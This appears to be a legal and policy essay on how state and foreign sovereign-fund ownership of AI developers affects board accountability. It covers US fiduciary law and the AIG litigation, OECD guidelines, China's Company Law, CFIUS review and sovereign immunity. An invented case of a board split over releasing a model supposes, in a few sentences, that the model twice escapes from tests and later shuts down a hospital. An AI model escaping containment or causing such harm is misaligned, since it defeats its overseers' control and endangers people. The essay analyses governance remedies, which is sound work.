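Majority ownership creates a different obstacle. *When the Government Is the Controlling Shareholder* (2011), written by Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock after the financial crisis had left the federal government in control of companies including AIG and General Motors, concludes that federal law largely displaces Delaware's limits on controlling shareholders and replaces them with little. Claimants can sue the United States only where Congress has allowed it. Congress permits some claims for damages, but not those that challenge officials' policy choices. It also allows claims for property taken without compensation, which go to a special federal court. Claimants can ask a court to set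 aside many unlawful agency actions, but they can't seek damages in the same claim. None of these routes closely resembles a suit for disloyalty in Delaware's Court of Chancery.

The AIG litigation supports their analysis. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered AIG a loan of up to $85 billion, and the government took 79.9% of the company in return. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the insurer's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the New York Fed for breach of fiduciary duty, arguing that the terms had cheated existing shareholders. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that Delaware's fiduciary duties could not apply to the rescue.

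In a separate case, *Starr v. United States*, Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled in 2015 that the government had no legal authority to demand the shares. He awarded Starr nothing, because AIG would probably have gone bankrupt without the loan. Another appeals court threw out the finding of illegality in 2017. It held that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided in 2013 not to pursue it.

A court might give less protection to a government that bought a developer in calm conditions than to one that made an emergency loan. The directors would still owe their usual duties, and a government order would not automatically excuse them. They might be the only people a shareholder could realistically sue, even if officials had made the decision.

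Making the government fully liable would not do much for public safety either, because a controller's duty of loyalty offers little protection against a dangerous release that benefits every shareholder.

### The OECD's remedies

The OECD's guidelines on the corporate governance of state-owned enterprises, last revised in 2024, are not binding. They mainly concern companies a state controls, so they probably would not cover a fund holding 5% of a developer, but their advice is still useful for a stake that small.

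The guidelines recommend separating the officials who manage the state's shares from those who regulate the market. Congress made a similar separation in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. For AI, one body could hold the shares, and a safety agency with its own budget and leaders could decide on bans. The separation would be weak if the president could dismiss the heads of both.

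They also call on states to disclose their objectives for a company and to stay out of its management. Informal requests are the main threat to this separation. In 2009, as the government was about to take a majority of General Motors, Congressman Barney Frank telephoned its chief executive and persuaded him to keep open a parts warehouse in Massachusetts. If every government instruction had to be written and published, investors and the public could see who had asked for a change. Some instructions to an AI developer might have to stay secret for security reasons, but a congressional committee could still receive them.

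The guidelines' third protection is an independent board. Governments should choose directors for their competence and exclude any politician who can materially influence the company's business. A developer could add a rule barring the state from removing a director for delaying a model on safety grounds.

AIG had a version of this separation, because three independent trustees held the government's shares. Wheeler thought the trust was mostly a formality. None of these protections would have settled the Anthropic disputes, because Washington was acting as a customer and a regulator. Settling those disputes would require limits on its procurement and export powers.

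### China's Company Law and Zhipu

China's revised Company Law, adopted in December 2023, goes further than Delaware law in three ways that matter here.

- A controlling shareholder or "actual controller" who instructs a director to harm the company or its shareholders is jointly liable with that director.
- A director who injures an outsider while doing the job, intentionally or through gross negligence, can owe compensation alongside the company.
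- In a company that the state wholly owns or controls, the Communist Party's organisation has a leading role and discusses major business matters.

The first two rules would fill gaps in American law, and the first contains no express exception for the state. The Party's role makes both rules harder to rely on. A Party committee can shape a decision without becoming a director, and the courts that would hear a claim are also under Party leadership. A private controller therefore has more reason than a government to fear the rule on instructions.

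Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is the Beijing developer of the GLM models and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In March 2025 alone, state-backed investors from the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested at least 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) in it. No single state fund is known to control Zhipu, so the provision giving the Party a leading role in state-controlled companies probably does not apply. Zhipu is still subject to a weaker provision that requires companies to support Party organisations formed within them.

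Suppose one of these city funds urges Zhipu to release a model early to bring jobs to its city. The directors agree without reading the safety tests, and criminals use the model to shut down a hospital. The hospital could sue Zhipu, and also the directors if their neglect was gross enough. The fund would probably escape liability, because it does not control the company and the rule on instructions covers only harm to the company and its shareholders. Combining several cities' stakes to show control might not work, since Chinese law does not treat state-controlled enterprises as related merely because the state controls them all.

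China partly separates regulation from ownership, as the OECD recommends. The national internet regulator assesses public AI services, while city governments invest in the companies that provide them. But both answer to the Communist Party, so a developer that the leadership considers strategically important may not face an independent regulator.

### The case for public ownership

The public already bears much of the risk of a safety failure, so sharing the profits with the public is reasonable. The US government eventually earned about $22.7 billion more from the AIG rescue than it had put in. Private shareholders can ignore harm that exceeds the company's assets, but a government has a reason to care about that harm because it has to deal with hospitals, power grids and voters after a disaster.

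As an owner with a board seat, a state could also learn of a model's escape within days and vote to replace directors who had ignored it, without waiting for a new statute. State ownership of a dangerous business can coexist with outside supervision, at least in a country with strong institutions. Norway, for example, owns 67% of the oil company Equinor and leaves safety to a separate regulator under a different ministry.

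Public ownership does not reliably make an operator careful. The Soviet state designed, owned and regulated the Chernobyl nuclear plant, and an international review in 1992 criticised the regulator's lack of independence. The argument for public ownership is strongest if no private owner would accept the necessary limits, or if a developer needs rescuing and a shutdown would be dangerous.

Altman's 5% is harder to defend as a safety measure. A fund without votes or inside information would distribute some of the industry's profits but give the public no new power over a reckless board. Adding votes would give the fund some influence, but also more of the conflicts of interest that come with ownership. A regulator with legal authority to inspect and block models would do more to prevent dangerous releases, without needing to own shares.

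## Foreign state funds and owners with opposed political aims

A Gulf state has little regulatory power over an American AI developer, but it can buy shares in one, usually through a sovereign wealth fund, which invests a government's money. Funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore have put billions of dollars into the leading developers. Their known stakes are small, and none of the funds appears to have a board seat at OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX.

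### Who holds what

In the table, a blank cell means that a holding is unconfirmed, not that it has been ruled out.

| State-linked owner | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX, including xAI's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Shareholder, size unpublished | Shareholder, size unpublished | Invested in xAI, size unpublished |
| Qatar Investment Authority | | Bought in three rounds from September 2025, size unpublished | Invested in xAI, size unpublished |
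| Public Investment Fund (Saudi Arabia) | | | About 1.1% of the shares |
| GIC (Singapore) | | About 1% | |
| Temasek (Singapore) | | Shareholder, size unpublished | |

The best figures are for SpaceX, because large investment managers must report their US-listed shares every quarter. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) held about 154 million SpaceX shares at the end of June 2026, according to CairoScene's *Saudi PIF Discloses $26.38 Billion Stake in SpaceX* (2026). Profile's *SpaceX раскрыла крупнейших инвесторов* puts the stake at 1.1% of the company. If PIF's shares carry one vote each, the fund would have about 0.24% of the votes, because Musk's founder shares carry ten votes each.

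PIF's AI company, Humain, also put $3 billion into xAI and expected its stake to convert into SpaceX shares, according to Mint's *SpaceX surged 19% on stock market debut*. It is unclear whether the 154 million shares include Humain's. By November, SpaceX made up 80% of PIF's US stock portfolio (Ehsan, 2026, *Saudi Arabia's Wealth Fund Has 80% of Its U.S. Stock Portfolio*). Still, the stake is only about 2% of the fund's $1 trillion in total assets.

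GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, owns about 1% of Anthropic, according to an unnamed source in *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (The Business Times). The stake, roughly 180 million shares, was worth about $15 billion at the offering price. If these are Class A shares, they probably carry 0.5% to 0.7% of the votes, because Class A shares together carry only 49.9%. GIC (2026) names MGX and Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, as significant investors in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round. *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* (Darasha) describes Qatar's three purchases.

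Asianet Newsable lists MGX among OpenAI's investors without giving the size of its stake. OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential, and the company won't go public before 2027, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. Anthropic's ownership should become clearer sooner because Anthropic listed in November, and the quarterly reports due in February 2027 should show some funds' holdings and whether they control the votes on those shares.

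Private investors often bargain for regular financial reports or other information in contracts that are rarely public. The Business Times identified only one venture capital firm with a seat on Anthropic's board, Spark Capital.

### Anthropic and Gulf money

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, owned roughly 8% of Anthropic, according to the newsletter Augment Pulse. FTX collapsed in 2022, and its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

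The largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. It paid about $500 million of the $884 million that the estate raised by selling roughly two-thirds of its shares. CNBC reported that the shares carried no voting rights. Anthropic had therefore refused money from one Gulf government but accepted another's fund as a passive owner.

In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Dario Amodei explained why he was seeking more Gulf investment. He wrote that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He accepted that investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar would probably enrich dictators. He wanted the investors to have a purely financial role, and he still opposed building large AI training centres in the region.

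Amodei also saw that the prospect of further investment could give these governments "soft power" over Anthropic. He proposed to take what money he could without making concessions and to refuse any later demands. No such demand has become public. An investor with 1% of the shares can't win a vote, but it can decline to join the next funding round, and non-voting shares don't prevent that.

Anthropic's stock market listing reduced its need for any single investor, but thezvi estimates that the company has committed roughly $800 billion to computing and will need to raise more money. Some investors are also becoming business partners. GIC is working with Anthropic on data centres, and Chong reports in *'IPO and beyond'* that GIC plans to remain a shareholder.

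The funds' stated motives are commercial. A source quoted in Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025) said Qatar's fund saw Anthropic as a leader in AI for businesses and for writing code.

### Investors close to domestic politicians

Some private shareholders have close ties to US politics. Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, holds SpaceX shares, according to The Next Web. Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded, holds about 3% of SpaceX. Thiel was the largest donor to JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Musk spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in 2024. Thrive Capital, an OpenAI investor, belongs to Joshua Kushner, the brother of Trump's son-in-law. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, has been a major donor to Democrats.

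Foreign and domestic interests can also overlap. In 2025 MGX used a digital currency issued by a Trump family company to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Trump administration decides what conditions to place on MGX's American investments. None of these investors is publicly known to have influenced a developer's safety decision, but their connections make it harder to treat a government and a private shareholder as separate checks on a board.

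### US review of foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury secretary, can review any purchase that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to review smaller stakes in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A small stake is covered if it gives the investor any of the following:

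- a seat or observer's place on the board, or the right to nominate someone to one
- access to important technical information that is not public
- a role in decisions about the technology, other than through voting shares

A 1% stake bought on the stock market without these rights would normally escape review. A fund largely owned by a foreign government must usually notify CFIUS before buying 25% or more of the votes in such a business.

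The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can approve an investment on conditions, such as barring the investor from seeing technical information, limiting its access to board meetings or requiring directors whom the US government has approved. The president can block a purchase or order the investor to sell, and courts can review little beyond the fairness of the procedure. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that US officials had forced a venture fund owned by Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, to sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip start-up that Sam Altman had backed.

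CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has put conditions on the stakes in the table. It also reviews investments for national security risks, and may not consider whether a board is careless about safety. CFIUS would worry about a fund that could obtain a model's weights, but it might not object to one that only wanted the model released sooner.

Reviewers also need to know who the investors are. In February 2026, two Democratic senators wrote to Pete Hegseth about reports that SpaceX, a major defence contractor, had secretly allowed investment from China (Warren and Kim, 2026). The reports, based on court records, described middlemen selling SpaceX shares to Chinese buyers. If the reports are accurate, limiting foreign investors' votes would not reveal whose money bought the shares.

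### What a fund's director owes

A nominee director owes duties to the company as a whole, even though a particular owner nominated her. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that someone who sits on two boards owes each company undiminished loyalty. If a state fund's employee sits on a developer's board and believes a delay would serve the developer best, she must vote for it even if the fund tells her not to. If she cannot judge the question independently, she should recuse herself.

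State funds take board seats. MGX, for example, acquired 15% of TikTok's American business in January 2026 and put one of its executives on the seven-member board.

Delaware law lets directors share more information with shareholders than the duty of loyalty might suggest. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Vice Chancellor Laster wrote that when a director openly serves as a shareholder's representative, the shareholder can generally see what the director sees. In a 2024 case involving the investor Carl Icahn, Laster limited this mainly to directors whom the shareholder has the right or the votes to appoint, and to directors who also help run the shareholder.

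A developer can use a confidentiality agreement to prevent a fund's director from sharing board information with the fund. It can also openly assign a subject to a committee that excludes the director. US federal law sets a stricter limit, because giving controlled technical data to a foreign person can count as an export even within the United States. If the director secretly told the fund that a model had escaped and the fund then traded shares, both could face insider trading claims.

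### When a claimant can sue a foreign state fund

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign states from most lawsuits in American courts. It also protects companies that a state owns directly and other organs of the state. The main exception is for commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States.

Courts decide whether a state's act is commercial by looking at the kind of act, not its purpose. Buying shares, voting them and negotiating a sale are commercial even if the aim is political, because a private investor can do the same. Imposing an export ban is not commercial. A claimant must also show that the lawsuit is based on the commercial act.

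A federal court in California has already applied this exception to PIF. In 2023 the PGA Tour, an American golf organisation, demanded documents from PIF in a lawsuit involving LIV Golf, a rival competition that PIF had created and funded. The court held that PIF's commercial activity removed its immunity from the demand. The parties dropped the lawsuit before an appeal court could rule. The case is weaker guidance for passive investments, because PIF ran LIV Golf far more closely than a 1% shareholder could run SpaceX.

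The US Supreme Court's *Bancec* decision (1983) affects which part of a state a claimant can pursue. A Cuban state bank had sued Citibank over an unpaid letter of credit, and Citibank wanted to subtract the value of its branches that Cuba had seized. The court said that American law normally treats a state and its companies as separate, but it allowed the subtraction because Cuba would otherwise have collected the money while avoiding its own debt. Someone who wins damages from Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) therefore can't usually collect them from Saudi Arabia, unless the state controls the fund so closely that the fund acts as its agent, or the separation would cause fraud or injustice.

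In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), banana workers claimed that a pesticide had injured them. Israel owned two of the companies involved through other companies. The court held that a state must itself own a majority of a company's shares for that ownership to make the company immune. Humain, which PIF owns, might therefore have less protection than PIF, though it could still argue that it is an organ of the state.

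The lack of a fiduciary duty is often a bigger obstacle to suing a foreign state fund than sovereign immunity. A passive shareholder with 1% of the votes owes the company no such duty, so a derivative suit against it would usually fail even if it had no immunity.

### Hypothetical: a model with three owners fighting over it

This example is invented. A listed Delaware developer has one class of voting shares, and its home government is the United States.

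| Owner | Votes | Directors | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, who run the company together | 45% | 4 | Undecided |
| Foreign state fund | 20% | 2 | Sell the model abroad |
| Home government | 10%, plus a veto over foreign sales | 1 | Use the model for defence |
| Public investors | 25% | None of their own | Mixed |

Two independent directors complete the nine-member board and form its safety committee. After the model escapes from tests twice, the committee recommends a six-month delay, but it has no power to order one.

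Five directors can decide whether to release the model. If the founders' four directors support the committee, the delay passes. If they want an immediate release, they need only one more vote, which the government's director would supply. The fund cannot force or prevent a release by itself. The government can veto foreign sales, but that veto cannot force the board to release the model. The government could still pressure the company through contracts or export controls, as it did with Anthropic.

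The government and the fund disagree about where the model should be used, but both want it released. The fund's directors could support early military use in exchange for the government later allowing sales abroad. The founders might accept because the deal satisfies two large investors and brings in revenue from both markets. The deal would be worse for safety than either owner's original plan.

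All nine directors owe duties to the company. So do the founders, who are a controlling shareholder under Delaware's statute because they act together, hold more than a third of the votes and run the business. The fund and the government are not controlling shareholders, since even together they hold only 30% of the votes, just short of the one-third minimum.

If CFIUS has barred the fund's directors from seeing technical test results, they cannot read the most important evidence, but they must still inform themselves before voting. They could rely in good faith on a summary from the safety committee, but they would struggle to justify voting to overrule the committee.

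Suppose the board releases the model, the model shuts down a hospital abroad, and the developer pays $3 billion to settle the claims. A shareholder could bring a derivative suit against the directors but would have to prove bad faith or disloyalty to recover damages. The founders would be exposed to liability if they received a private benefit, such as a contract between the fund and another of their companies.

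The shareholder could accuse the fund of knowingly helping directors breach their duties. The fund's bargaining over the release would probably count as commercial activity, so immunity might not protect it. The shareholder would still need evidence that the fund knew of a breach. The federal government would be much safer because its decision about the veto was a policy choice.

**How blame can be shifted.** Each party can point to someone else, so the company's records would matter more than the percentages.

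| Party | Likely excuse | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | The military needed the model | Minutes, and messages with officials |
| Home government | The board made the decision | Written requests and any offer about the veto |
| Foreign fund | It had only two directors | Instructions to those directors and contracts signed after the release |
| Safety committee | It could only advise | Its report and whether it objected to the final vote |

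### Do divided owners check one another?

The case for divided ownership is that each large owner has the power and the motive to watch the others. In a 2005 study of Finnish listed companies, Benjamin Maury and Anete Pajuste found that companies were worth more when their large shareholders had more equal voting power. They thought this was partly because a second large owner could stop a controlling family from enriching itself. The result also depended on who the owners were.

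This is good evidence about owners taking money from one another, but weak evidence about harm to outsiders. In the hypothetical, the fund would probably object to an overpriced deal with the founders, but not to a dangerous release that raised the value of its shares.

Critics of divided ownership can point to EADS, the European aerospace group now called Airbus. Its French and German owners shared power from its creation in 2000, with two chairmen and two chief executives. In 2006 the group announced long delays to its A380 airliner, largely because teams in Hamburg and Toulouse had used incompatible versions of their design software and the wiring did not fit. Critics blamed the split between the two countries for slowing decisions and hiding bad news, though incompatible software can cause trouble after any merger.

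EADS simplified its leadership in 2007, and in 2013 its government shareholders gave up their role in choosing directors but kept capped shareholdings. This let the group have owners with different national interests without giving each of them part of the board.

Divided owners are most likely to check one another when they disagree about the decision itself. If the home government in the hypothetical wanted the delay, its director would vote with the committee, but the committee would still need the founders' support. When the owners disagree only about who should profit from a release, the committee gains no ally, and each owner can deny responsibility for what happens.

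### Comparing the remedies

Four changes could make the company in the hypothetical more answerable.

| Remedy | Effect in the hypothetical | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares for the fund and the home government | Removes 30% of the votes and could end their board seats | Raises the founders' share of the remaining votes to 64% |
| Recorded recusals | Leaves out the three directors chosen by the fund and the home government | Founders' directors win four votes to two |
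| Disclosure of owners' instructions | Gives shareholders and investigators evidence | Does not change the vote, and owners may give instructions informally |
| Safety decision reserved to independent directors | Lets the committee impose the delay | Founders may be able to replace the committee |

Non-voting shares suit an owner whose political influence is the main concern, and Anthropic already issues them to Google and Amazon. But they leave the other owners with more power. In this example, taking votes from two governments would give founders with 45% a majority of the votes. Recusals shift power on the board in the same way. Both remedies work better at a company where nobody else is close to control.

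Disclosure would take little effort and would be useful alongside any other remedy. The company could require each large owner to put requests about a model's release in writing, and the safety committee could publish a yearly summary that leaves out defence secrets. An owner could still telephone a director, but a director who acted on the call without recording it would be breaking the company's rules.

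Reserving the decision to independent directors is the only remedy in the table that would produce the delay. The company's charter would have to give them that power expressly. It could also let public investors elect these directors separately, so that the founders and the government could not use their combined 55% of the votes to dismiss them without cause. Public investors might choose directors who care more about profit than safety, but those directors would at least have to make the decision under their own names.

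Two people could then stop a product on which the whole company depends. To keep them accountable too, the charter could limit each delay to 90 days unless they renewed it with written reasons. The home government could still use its legal powers to demand the model, but the committee's written decision would show that the government had received the warning before making the demand.
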